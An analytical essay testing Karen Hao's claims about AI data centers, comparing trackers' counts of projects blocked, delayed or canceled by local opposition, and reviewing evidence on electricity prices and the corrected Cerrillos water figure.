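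In the same September briefing, Data Center Watch found only limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections. The subject became more prominent in the November midterms. In the NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and 87 percent called them at least some factor, according to the trade publication DCD's *NBC exit poll*. Those numbers probably overstate the effect, because a voter who is asked about one issue can easily call it major, then say the same about prices, immigration and health care. People who want more data centers could also call them a major factor.

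DCD also reports a "heavy weighting towards Democrats," which doesn't fit Hao's claim as well. One likely explanation is that a Republican can speak against a data center at a county meeting and stay loyal to his party, but in a race for Congress he might have to vote against the party of a president who promotes data centers. A Democrat who dislikes data centers faces no such conflict. Hao's description therefore fits the county meetings better than the midterms.

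## The $100 billion figure and what it shows

Karen Hao gave no source for her claim that protests had stalled over $100 billion worth of data centers in 2025, but she most likely got the figure, directly or through the press, from Data Center Watch. Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated* lists at least $156 billion in blocked or delayed projects for that year, though it gives $152 billion a few lines earlier. It doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to matter here.

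Hao may instead have remembered a figure for a single quarter. Data Center Watch's *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition* counted $98 billion between late March and June 2025, which S&P Global rounded to "an estimated $100 billion." Either way, the number comes from the same firm, and "over $100 billion" is well below its total for the year. Hao didn't inflate the figure, but it means less than most listeners probably assumed.

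### Who produces the figure

The best-known measure of the protesters' success comes from a company that works for the industry they oppose. 10a Labs, the company behind Data Center Watch, provides research and analysis to AI companies and other American technology firms, according to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025). Data Center Watch calls itself a consulting firm that helps clients "identify and evaluate political risks" to large data center projects.

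This makes it unlikely that the firm exaggerates out of sympathy. But it sells advice about the risk, so it has a commercial reason to make the risk look big. It gives away the headline totals and charges for the details. Data Center Watch listed its report on the second quarter of 2025 at $2,500. For the second half of that year, it offered eight slides for general readers or a 36-page briefing with data on each project, at a price it gave only on request.

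Readers who haven't paid can't check which projects make up the $156 billion. The first report, from spring 2025, is free and describes every project in its total of $64 billion over about two years. It is the best place to see how the firm calculates its totals, though the firm may have changed its method since.

### How Data Center Watch counts

For the first report, which covered 28 states, the firm's analysts searched local news, government filings, petitions, social media and officials' statements. According to Exponent, the analysts used large language models for part of this work.

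They then put each contested project into one of two categories:

- **Blocked:** the authorities refused a permit, or the developer withdrew in response to local opposition, and the project has definitively stopped.
- **Delayed:** the original timetable has slipped, for example because of a lawsuit or a longer review, but the developer is still seeking approval.

If a developer revives a blocked project, the analysts reclassify it as delayed. If the developer proposes a similar project at a nearby site, the analysts treat it as new and still count the old one as blocked. They then add up the investment that developers have announced, so a project with no announced value adds nothing to the total.

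An announced value is what a developer says it will spend if it builds everything, often over many years. Developers have good reason to name a large number because it impresses county officials who are thinking about tax revenue. When a county rejects a rezoning, the developer has spent hardly any of that money. So $100 billion in stalled projects doesn't mean that companies lost $100 billion or cut their spending by that amount.

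The first report lists 16 projects. Six were blocked, with announced values totaling $17.8 billion, and ten were delayed, totaling $46.7 billion. (Data Center Watch gives these totals as $18 billion and $46 billion.) More than 70 percent of the combined value was therefore in projects that developers were still trying to build.

Some of the delays were short. Fort Worth's zoning commission voted against a $750 million campus in July 2024, and the city council approved it two months later. In Santa Clara, California, planners refused a permit to GI Partners in March 2024, and the council granted it in August. Data Center Watch valued that project at $79 million, the price GI Partners had paid for the property, and counted all of it as delayed. If the company's cost of capital is 10 percent a year, holding the property for five extra months would cost it about $3.3 million, or about 4 percent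 of the amount counted as delayed.

Three projects also make up nearly four fifths of the $64 billion: the Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia ($24.7 billion), a proposal in Arizona ($14 billion), and another in Culpeper County, Virginia ($12 billion). Because a few huge projects dominate the sum, totals vary widely from one quarter to the next. Counting Project Jupiter in New Mexico, at up to $165 billion, as delayed would add more to the total than everything Data Center Watch found in 2025.

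The firm warns that attributing delays only to opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape," and mentions utility connections, economic incentives and market conditions as other factors. Most people who quote the figure leave this out, including Hao, who said that the protests had "successfully stalled" the projects.

The causes are often hard to separate even in a single case. Fortune (2026) describes a developer that gave up a planned 250-megawatt data center and blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction. Residents had also protested, signed petitions and attended meetings about water, air quality and costs. The developer's explanation doesn't rule out the protest as a cause, because the residents' complaints may have led officials to change the zoning. But the protest deserves much less credit if officials would have changed it anyway.

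### The $14 billion project near Buckeye

Most of the $18 billion in blocked projects was a single proposal. Tract, a Denver company that prepares land for data centers, planned 30 buildings on about 1,000 acres outside Phoenix, next to the cities of Goodyear and Buckeye, according to The Real Deal's *Tract Drops $14B Plan to Build Data Centers Outside Phoenix* (2024). Tract valued the plan, called Project Range, at $14 billion and withdrew it in April 2024. Without it, Data Center Watch's blocked total falls to about $4 billion, a small total for two years and 28 states.

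Protesters also had a limited role in the withdrawal. In *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, written for the climate consultancy Carbon Direct, Gutierrez (2026) found that the project never reached a public hearing and that almost no residents testified. City planners in Goodyear and Buckeye wrote letters objecting to the height of the buildings and to a land use that didn't fit their plans. Neither city could veto the project, because the land lay outside both. Gutierrez nevertheless classifies the case as a veto by professional staff, though he gives some credit to a growing coalition called No Desert Data Center, and Data Center Watch writes that residents pressed the authorities to refuse the project.

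In August 2024, four months after the withdrawal (three by Data Center Watch's dating), Tract announced that it had bought 2,069 acres elsewhere in Buckeye. This time it had the mayor's support. The new campus would have 40 buildings, use 1.8 gigawatts and cost $20 billion, according to The Real Deal (2024). Construction could take 15 years.

The timing suggests that Tract did not simply move the project down the road and make it bigger. Tract (2024) described the purchase as the result of a 24-month effort with the city and the state, so the company had begun work on the second site long before it gave up the first. DatacenterDynamics calls the new campus Tract's second attempt in Buckeye. Outsiders can't be sure why the company pursued two sites. It may have meant to build on both, in which case the planners' letters ended one project for good, or it may have expected to lose one.

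Data Center Watch reports the second campus, but under its rules the $14 billion stays in the blocked total and the $20 billion isn't subtracted. That is a sensible way to count how often local opposition succeeds, but a bad way to estimate how much less the industry will build. In September 2025, the Phoenix area still had about 1,300 megawatts of projects under construction and 4,154 megawatts planned, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission (2025), which regulates the state's utilities.

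### Lost, moved or postponed

A stalled project is lost if nobody ever builds the capacity, moved if the developer builds it somewhere else, and postponed if the developer builds it on the same site later. Residents who don't want to live next to a data center win in the first two cases. Hao wants to slow the industry as a whole, and moving a project to the next county barely serves that goal.

The industry's losses are the hardest to prove. In August 2025, after several hundred residents filled a meeting, the commissioners of Monroe County, Georgia, voted 5–0 against a $6 billion data center. To know whether the industry lost the project or just moved it, someone would have to find out what the developer and its intended customer did afterward, perhaps in another state and under another name.

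Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that developers move most serious projects instead of canceling them. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data center construction. Experienced developers, they write, hold land in several places and often withdraw before a vote so that opponents elsewhere can't point to a public rejection. The developers then redesign the project, as DC Blox did in Henrico County, or take it to a friendlier county.

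Withdrawing a plan can also preserve a developer's option to resubmit it. In September 2025, Google withdrew its plan for a data center in Franklin Township, Indianapolis, minutes before the decisive council vote. According to Gutierrez, a denial would have forced the company to wait a year before applying again, while a withdrawal let it refile within three months. Avison Young's *U.S. data center update* reported that Tract withdrew its plan for a 700-acre campus in Chesterfield, Virginia, in July 2025 and intended to resubmit it.

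Officials sometimes anticipate that a developer will withdraw a proposal and resubmit it later. In April 2025, the supervisors of Pittsylvania County, Virginia, refused to let the developer Balico withdraw its proposal for a data center campus with its own gas plant, and then voted the proposal down. The refusal kept Balico from easily resubmitting the proposal, but it didn't stop the company from looking for land in another county.

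Data Center Watch's two categories only partly match these outcomes. A blocked project may be lost or moved, as in Buckeye. A delayed project usually ends up postponed, but it can also be lost after years in court. None of the trackers seems to publish a total that accounts for what each developer eventually built, and a claim that protests slowed AI should rest on such a total.

### Counting only cancellations

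Heatmap Pro, a paid research service run by the energy and climate news organization Heatmap, counts only data center projects canceled after local opposition. It found at least 25 in 2025, compared with six in 2024 and two in 2023. The projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts in total, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. All but four were canceled in the second half of the year.

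Local people were contesting at least 99 of the 770 planned data centers that Heatmap knew about, or about one in eight, so most had apparently met no organized opposition. But sustained opposition was quite effective, and about 40 percent of the projects that faced it were eventually canceled.

Heatmap found only four cancellations in the first six months of 2025, whereas Data Center Watch found 20 blocked or delayed projects in the second quarter alone, so most of the 20 were probably delayed rather than blocked. Data Center Watch describes the second half of 2025 as the turning point, yet the second quarter accounts for more than 60 percent of the value of the projects it counted as blocked or delayed that year. The number of fights was rising while the value of the stalled projects fell, presumably because a few very expensive proposals had run into trouble in the spring.

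Both organizations found much more in 2026. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 blocked or delayed projects in the first quarter, worth about $130 billion. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) gives a figure about half as large for the second quarter. The drop may mean little, because the totals are usually volatile and Uko writes only of "blocked" projects, while the firm's other quarterly figures include delays.

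In October, Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) put a dollar value on cancellations for the first time. It counted at least $260 billion in canceled projects over nine months, about half of it in the third quarter. The third-quarter cancellations were worth more than all those Heatmap counted in 2025, so the 2025 total was below roughly $130 billion. Heatmap believes it is undercounting, because only about 60 percent of data center projects disclose their planned investment, and early proposals, which fail most often, are the least likely to disclose it.

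Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, keeps a third tracker. It counted 16 data centers stopped by community opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, and estimated their value at $64 billion, which coincidentally matches the total in Data Center Watch's first report. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally rejected seven of the projects and blocked four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five.

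Two organizations counted cancellations over the same three months, and one total was twice the other. Heatmap searched financial information as well as public records, which may have turned up values that Relae didn't have. Relae's method, as Gutierrez described it in July, also leaves out projects without enough public documentation and those under 100 megawatts that aren't explicitly for AI. Two or three very large projects could account for the gap of more than $60 billion, which is too big for small projects to explain.

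*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) puts Relae's total since 2024 at $271 million, but Johnson almost certainly meant $271 billion. The smaller figure can't be right, because the third quarter of 2026 alone came to $64 billion. Gutierrez found between $137 billion and $172 billion for January 2024 to mid-May 2026. Adding the $64 billion gives $201 billion to $236 billion, and the six weeks between mid-May and the end of June, along with any revisions, could account for the rest.

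Even that total includes delays as well as cancellations. Gutierrez writes at one point that opposition led to the "cancellation" of more than $170 billion in investment, but that is the top of his own range, and 14 of his 46 projects were only stalled by a court order, a moratorium or an unresolved dispute. His categories also add up to 47 projects rather than 46, a small error that can happen when people compile these lists by hand from local news.

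At the low end, the consultancy STL Partners put disrupted investment at about $77 billion in the United States and about $42 billion in Europe, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026). These figures include delays as well as cancellations.

| Count | Period | What it includes | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | About two years to March 2025 | Blocked and delayed | 16 | $64 billion |
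| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2025 | Blocked and delayed | 20 | $98 billion |
| Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | Blocked and delayed | Dozens | $152 billion or $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | Blocked and delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in Uko | Second quarter of 2026 | "Blocked" | Not given | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro, in Gizmodo | All of 2025 | Canceled | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts |
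| Heatmap | First nine months of 2026 | Canceled | Not given | $260 billion |
| Carbon Direct, in Gutierrez | January 2024 to mid-May 2026 | Canceled and stalled | 46 | $137 billion to $172 billion |
| Relae, in McLaren | Third quarter of 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |

### Why the totals can't be added together

Adding Data Center Watch's figures for the first two quarters of 2026 to Relae's for the third gives $262 billion, which matches Heatmap's total for the same nine months almost exactly, but only by coincidence. Data Center Watch's figures include projects that were merely delayed, which Heatmap leaves out. Half of Heatmap's total also falls in the third quarter, compared with only a fourth of the combined sum.

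Adding up all three trackers' figures would be worse, because they often count the same projects. Gutierrez started from Data Center Watch's list and took his yearly cancellation numbers from Heatmap, so agreement between the trackers is weaker evidence than it looks. If Data Center Watch misread a local news story, the mistake could easily reappear in Relae's data.

Adding up even a single tracker's quarterly totals may count some projects twice. If a $10 billion project loses a vote in March and the developer appeals, Data Center Watch would count it as delayed in the first quarter. If the developer then gives up in August, the project would count as blocked in the third. Anyone who added the quarters without the list of project names could count $20 billion instead of $10 billion. Something similar may have happened with the Digital Gateway in Prince William County. It was on the first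 list as delayed, and Knuhtsen and colleagues mention that Compass, one of its two developers, has since withdrawn.

The dollar figures aren't always comparable. One developer may announce only the cost of land and buildings, while another includes the chips, which can cost more than everything else in an AI data center. Gutierrez's case studies list Amazon's Warrenton project at $39 million, the price of the land, because Amazon never disclosed the cost of the campus. Gigawatts would be a better unit, since they are a closer measure of how much computing a site could support. But only 15 of Gutierrez's 46 projects have a disclosed capacity, totaling about 8.2 gigawatts.

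The safest comparisons use a single tracker and count projects rather than dollars. Heatmap counted two cancellations in 2023 and 25 in 2025, and Relae's count more than doubled between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Part of the increase reflects the growing number of proposed data centers. But Heatmap also found that about half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 were canceled, up from its earlier estimate of 40 percent, and the growth in proposals can't explain that higher rate.

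### Did the stalled projects slow the industry down?

Company spending shows no sign of a slowdown. Heatmap reports that the largest American technology companies were expected to invest more than $800 billion in data centers and AI in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion in 2025, so spending was expected to roughly double in the year when the trackers recorded the most cancellations. It might have grown faster without the opposition, but nobody can observe that.

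The $800 billion is one year of spending, including chips for data centers that already have permits, while the $260 billion is what developers said they would spend over the whole life of their projects. Tract's second campus in Buckeye, for example, at $20 billion over 15 years, averages about $1.3 billion a year. Dividing $260 billion by $800 billion therefore doesn't show that protesters stopped a third of the boom.

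Electricity gives a rough idea of the cancellations' scale. S&P Global expected American data centers to draw 82.3 gigawatts from utilities in 2026, about 18 gigawatts, or 28 percent, more than the year before. The 4.7 gigawatts that Heatmap counted as canceled in 2025 would be about a quarter of that increase. But developers propose far more than they build. Peter Freed, who used to direct energy strategy at Meta, told Heatmap he expected only about 10 percent of current projects to be finished. If the canceled projects had the same chance, the expected loss is about half a gigawatt, or less than 3 percent of one year's growth. The loss could be larger, because residents may fight hardest against the projects that look most likely to be built.

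The construction figures are less comfortable for the industry. *Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies* (Innis, 2026) reported in February that data center construction in major North American markets fell for the first time since 2020 because of project delays, while vacancies reached a record low. Weaker demand would have raised vacancies, so the record low suggests that builders couldn't keep up. Low vacancy also lets the owners of existing data centers charge more, so some of the largest companies in the business may benefit when a county rejects a newcomer's project.

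The decline doesn't show that protesters caused the delays. It also covers only major markets, and some developers had moved to smaller ones, partly to find electricity and partly to avoid neighbors.

In the same month, the research company Sightline Climate predicted that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity planned for 2026 would not come online by the end of the year (Wang, 2026, *Data center outlook*). Up to 11 gigawatts had been announced but showed no sign of construction. Since a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, many of these projects were already too late to finish that year. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) attributes the delays to limited power, a shortage of grid equipment and growing community opposition.

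Knuhtsen and colleagues think this prediction is badly wrong. Sightline estimated that about 5 gigawatts were under construction in the United States, but SemiAnalysis, using satellite images, found more than that at the two largest hyperscale companies alone. They think the delayed half consisted mostly of plans that nobody should have expected in 2026. They give the example of Data City, a 5-gigawatt campus that was supposed to open its first 300 megawatts that year. Its developer's website had little besides a contact button, and satellite images showed no work on the land. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its own forecast for hyperscale companies' 2026 construction by only about 1 percent, and its forecast for rented data centers by less than 5 percent.

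SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, so it has an interest in calling its competitors careless, but other evidence supports its point about speculative plans. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts from large users, most of them data centers. The highest demand ever recorded on that grid is about 85 gigawatts. Most of those data centers will never be built, whether or not anyone protests.

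Construction can also run late for reasons other than local opposition. In March 2025, the developer of a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius promised the first 50 megawatts within four months. Suppliers delivered late and the cooling equipment took much longer to install than the walls, so the job took ten or eleven months, SemiAnalysis estimates. At Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, the causes of delay included permits, weather and a redesign for new Nvidia chips. Connecting to the grid takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, and the wait for some transformer parts is three to five years. A town council's six-month moratorium is minor by comparison, unless it adds to these other delays.

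Project Jupiter shows how the causes can combine. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that the campus would start serving customers in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects no power there until 2029. It mainly blames the gas pipeline, for which the developers had found no workable route, and a plan to split the power plant in two so that each half stayed just under a federal pollution threshold. It adds that organized opposition slowed every step. Unlike most canceled proposals, Project Jupiter has money, a customer and buildings. A two-year delay there may well deprive the industry of more computing power this decade than a dozen rejected rezonings would.

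Knuhtsen and colleagues accept that opposition sometimes does this to a serious project, though they consider it rare. They are too quick to treat the rejected rezonings as irrelevant. Their forecast is about 2026, and by their own account it can take more than four years to get from buying land to opening a data center. A project that lost its rezoning in 2025 would not have opened in 2026 anyway. Its loss will matter, if at all, around 2029, when the companies may have fewer approved sites than they need. The large surplus of early proposals gives them some protection, but those proposals are speculative and may lack land with power, water and a county willing to approve them.

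Their article also appeared in June, before the sharp rise in cancellations that Heatmap found for the third quarter. They dismissed moratoria because the Indiana counties that adopted them had no data centers and Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide halt, had less than 5 megawatts planned. That argument doesn't apply to the Texas pause on grid connections, since Texas is one of the places where companies most want to build. Heatmap's $260 billion leaves out some projects that state measures like this one have held up.

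Heatmap counted about $1 trillion in planned data centers facing sustained or meaningful opposition by October 2026. If half of those projects fail, as has happened so far in 2026, companies will have to replace a very large number of sites. They can probably do it, but they will have to spend more on reserve land, payments to counties and their own power plants. So far the protests have mostly changed where companies build and what they must offer. Any effect on how much they build would appear only toward the end of the decade.

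## The complaints about power, water and jobs, tested

Hao told Democracy Now! that data centers use enormous amounts of energy, take fresh water and are "hiking up people's utility prices," all for a technology that makes billionaires richer. The energy claim is the easiest to confirm. American data centers used about 180 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, roughly as much as 17 million homes, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and colleagues, 2026), a literature review partly funded by Google's philanthropic arm. That was about 4.5 percent of the country's electricity, and forecasts for 2030 range from 9 to 17 percent. The total isn't all AI, since data centers also run streaming services, online shops and cloud storage.

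### How a data center can raise or lower a household's bill

Much of a utility's spending goes to poles, wires and power plants, and hardly changes with how much power it sells. If these fixed costs are $600 million a year and customers buy 10 billion kilowatt-hours, each kilowatt-hour has to cover 6 cents of them. If a data center buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours and the utility can serve it with existing equipment, that falls to 5 cents and everyone's rates go down. Usually, though, the utility has to add equipment. In this example, rates fall if the new equipment costs less than $120 million a year and rise if it costs more.

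Other customers also pay for some of the equipment that data centers need. A data center may pay for the substation next door, while all customers share the cost of a power line 50 miles away. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis of PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. According to the analysis, utilities in seven of those states charged their customers $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects that connected data centers.

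Data centers also push up the price of power itself. Grid operators generally run the cheapest plants first, and in wholesale markets the most expensive plant they need sets the price for all of them. When demand rises, they have to turn on more expensive plants. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, models this hour by hour for more than 3,000 generating units, with and without data centers. It estimates that data centers raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent nationwide, and by more than 10 percent in the region that includes northern Virginia. In Texas, which has the second most data center capacity, the increase was under $1 per megawatt-hour, probably because developers built so many new power plants there.

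If wholesale power makes up 40 percent of a household's bill, a 2 to 6 percent increase in its price adds about 1 to 2 percent to the bill. The model also leaves out any savings from sharing fixed costs. In October, EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) gave higher figures from the Dallas research, presumably from a revised version, of 6.9 percent nationwide by 2025 and 15 percent in northern Virginia.

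PJM also runs a capacity market, in which it pays power plants to promise to be available in a future year. The price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024 to $329 for 2026 and $334 for 2027. Howland (2026) reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centers, including $6.3 billion from the latest auction. Spread evenly over the 65 million people PJM serves, $6.3 billion is about $97 each, although businesses, including the data centers themselves, pay a large part of it.

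Some of that money pays for capacity to meet demand that may never appear. PJM bases its auctions on forecasts, and developers propose far more data centers than they build. In November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from its forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*.

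### What studies of actual bills have found

Researchers studying retail prices have mostly found small effects, and they disagree about the direction. An MIT working paper that EconoTimes describes used utility data from 2010 to 2024 and found that data centers raised household prices by 2.1 percent. The increase was 5.6 percent at investor-owned utilities, and cooperatives had no increase. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compared counties before and after their first data center opened with similar counties that had none. They found that retail prices rose by about 5 percent, but could measure this only where a utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect.

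Rana, Kaps and Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, studied 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that served them. In *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, Nordqvist (2026) reports their estimate that the data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised household electricity prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, or $1.70 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. That was about 4 percent of the total price increase over the period. The researchers found no clear increase from data centers owned by the big technology companies. The increase came from colocation centers, whose owners rent space to other businesses.

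In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, that data centers lowered household rates. Two of the three work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its money from utilities. Companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make data centers appear to lower bills even if they had no effect. To account for this, the researchers used a 1947 map of planned interstate highways. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow the interstates and data centers tend to follow the cables, but the 1947 plan shouldn't otherwise affect today's power prices, once the researchers allow for each state's population and economy.

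With this method, Watten and colleagues estimate that every 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered household rates by about 0.4 percent between 2015 and 2024. The effect was half as large when they used only the years from 2019 on. The map is an ingenious but imperfect choice, because interstates also attracted factories and warehouses, which help pay for the grid too. The estimate may therefore include savings that came from those businesses. They also warn that shortages of gas turbines and transformers could reverse the effect, because new equipment would then cost more than the old.

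In *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?*, Tuvel (2026) answers "mostly not yet" for household bills. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) reports two estimates for whole utilities, one of 35 cents more a month and another of $2 less, neither distinguishable from zero. But New Jersey belongs to the PJM regional grid, where a data center in Virginia can raise the capacity price for everyone, and comparing places within New Jersey can't detect an increase they all share.

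Most of this evidence also stops in 2024 or 2025, and costs may take time to reach customers. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found that electricity prices rose later than employment. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modeled what would happen in Texas if developers built all 371 announced projects, totaling 38.9 gigawatts, by 2030. In one representative case, household power cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 more a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. That is almost ten times the Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate, though developers are unlikely to build everything they announce. Goldman Sachs expects the AI build-out to raise electricity costs by 6 percent between 2026 and 2027 and another 3 percent by 2028, according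 to Fortune (2026).

Hao is therefore right about wholesale prices and about PJM, and she may turn out to be right about much of the country. But data centers have so far done much less to raise American bills than old grid equipment, storms, wildfires and the price of natural gas. California has some of the highest rates in the country, yet Kay and colleagues estimate that data centers raise wholesale prices there by less than $0.75 per megawatt-hour, even in their highest estimate. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reports that even in PJM, data centers made up 9 percent of wholesale costs in the first part of 2026, while total costs rose by 46 percent.

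Even a small increase in electricity bills can hurt. About 24 percent of American households could not pay an electricity bill in full at some point in 2024, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers* describes a study in which poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs.

### Rules to protect households

Several states are trying to make data centers pay for what utilities build for them. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued long-term contracts or minimum bills. Under a minimum bill in Ohio, new data centers that buy power from the utility AEP Ohio have had to pay since July 2025 for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A developer that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 still pays for 85, so other customers don't have to cover most of the shortfall. After the rule took effect,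 requests for power in AEP Ohio's territory fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many of the requests had not been serious.

Oregon passed a law in 2025 that puts very large electricity users in a separate customer class, so regulators can charge them for the costs they cause. Georgia also has a special rate class. A former federal environmental official, writing for SuperTalk, partly credits it for the state's three-year rate freeze.

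These rules do less about wholesale prices, which caused 68 percent of the increase for households in the Texas model. Transmission charges caused the other 32 percent. A data center can pay for every wire it needs and still make its neighbors' power more expensive by bidding for the same electricity. One remedy is to build more supply. When Zhou and colleagues allowed new gas plants near the data centers in the model, the increase fell to 0.92 cents, but neighbors may have to live with the exhaust from such plants. Another remedy is to charge data centers more than it costs to serve them. *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight*, from the environmental group NRDC, recommends this to lower everyone else's rates.

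Utilities may not pass any savings on to customers. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, accuses some utilities of calculating rates from updated costs but old, lower sales figures. For example, if costs are $660 million and sales have grown from 10 billion to 12 billion kilowatt-hours, the proper rate is 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, but a utility using the old sales figure would ask for 6.6 cents.

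In March 2026, seven large technology companies also signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and more than 300 organizations had joined by October. Anthropic says it will cover price increases that its data centers cause. Ari Peskoe, an electricity law expert at Harvard, thinks the pledge doesn't change the math, according to the Salata Institute's *The data center boom is colliding with the grid’s hardest problems* (2026). Unlike a tariff, which a regulator can enforce, a pledge gives households no obvious means of enforcement.

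### The mistake about Cerrillos

In *Empire of AI*, Hao described a data center that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people on the edge of Santiago, Chile. Members of MOSACAT, a local group that campaigns on water, read Google's 347-page environmental filing and found that the data center could use 169 liters of drinking water a second. Hao wrote that this could be "more than one thousand times the amount of water" that the population of Cerrillos used.

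Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organization in Washington and writes a blog, saw that this couldn't be right and explained why in a post, *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025). Hao's endnote gave the population's use as 5,097,946 liters a year. Divided among 88,000 people, that is about 0.16 liters a day each, less than a glass of water for drinking, cooking, washing and flushing the toilet. Masley guessed that someone had confused liters with cubic meters, which are 1,000 liters each.

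Hao replied that the number had seemed strange to her too. It came from the local water authority's answer to a freedom of information request, and her Chilean collaborator had asked the authority whether it had mixed up its units but got no answer. Hao then relied on Chilean journalists and organizations who corroborated the figure. After Masley's post, she and her collaborator checked again and confirmed that the document gave liters instead of cubic meters. Hao (2025) took full responsibility in her correction of 17 December 2025. Residents had used about 5.1 billion liters in 2019, or 159 liters a day each, an ordinary amount.

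According to the corrected sentence, the data center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos." That is true of the maximum Google could have taken, 169 liters a second all year. Masley also objected that data centers rarely come close to their maximum. He pointed to Google's site in The Dalles, Oregon, which had permission to take about the same amount but used about a fifth of it in a year, 275 million gallons (1.04 billion liters).

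| Data center's yearly use | Residents' yearly use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5.33 billion liters (maximum) | 5.1 million liters (wrong units) | 1,045 |
| 5.33 billion liters (maximum) | 5.1 billion liters (corrected) | 1.05 |
| 1.04 billion liters (as in The Dalles) | 5.1 billion liters (corrected) | 0.20 |

Hao kept the maximum because nobody knows how much less a data center that hasn't been built would use, and because companies can ask for more water later. Amazon did so in Aragon, Spain, where it sought 48 percent more for three existing sites. Both reasons are reasonable, and "could use" is accurate. But many readers will take the number as a forecast, and Hao could have prevented that by saying it was the legal maximum.

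Masley made a smaller error of his own. He rounded the likely use up to a million gallons (3.8 million liters) a day, which comes to 1.39 billion liters a year, but he gave the yearly total as 1.77 billion. The corrected total is 2.6 percent of what the local water system sold in 2019 to about 650,000 people in Cerrillos and neighboring areas, close to the 3 percent he reported.

Hao also corrected a second passage. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The researchers she cited had estimated that amount for water withdrawal, which includes water that a power plant takes from a river for cooling and then returns. They expected only about a tenth of it to evaporate. She changed "consume" to "use" and explained that the total includes water for generating electricity. Masley praised her for both corrections.

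### Does the water matter?

Masley thinks people worry far too much about AI's water use. His post on the book cites an estimate for 2025 that data centers in Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, use 905 million gallons, or 0.12 percent of the county's water. Golf courses there use about 29 billion gallons. When OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Iowa, Microsoft's data centers used 11.5 million gallons in one month. Masley calculates that 14 acres of corn need the same amount. In *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, a podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026), he estimates that 200 to 1,000 chatbot prompts would raise an average American's water use or emissions by 1 percent.

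These comparisons are a good answer to someone who feels guilty about asking a chatbot for a recipe, but they are less useful to a town that has to supply a data center. Iowa corn is watered mostly by rain, while the data centers near Des Moines took 6 percent of their district's water that month, from the same pipes as everyone else. A county average can also hide a well that is running dry, and data centers need the most cooling on the hottest days, when residents want more water too. In the podcast, Masley puts the data centers' share in Loudoun County, Virginia, at about 10 percent.

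In a WIRED article that Undark republished, experts took a position between Hao's and Masley's. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, said that water for data centers is not a national crisis in the near term but will be "a big problem" in places already short of it. Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the energy use of computers for decades, thinks people tend to exaggerate their environmental effects, but he still wants officials to examine each design in its own location.

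Cerrillos was one of the places short of water, because Chile had been in a severe drought for nine years when Google applied. A court ordered the company to reconsider how climate change would affect the aquifer, and Google halted the project in 2024. The objection was reasonable even with the correct numbers, since a fifth of what 88,000 people use is a lot of drinking water to give a data center during a drought.

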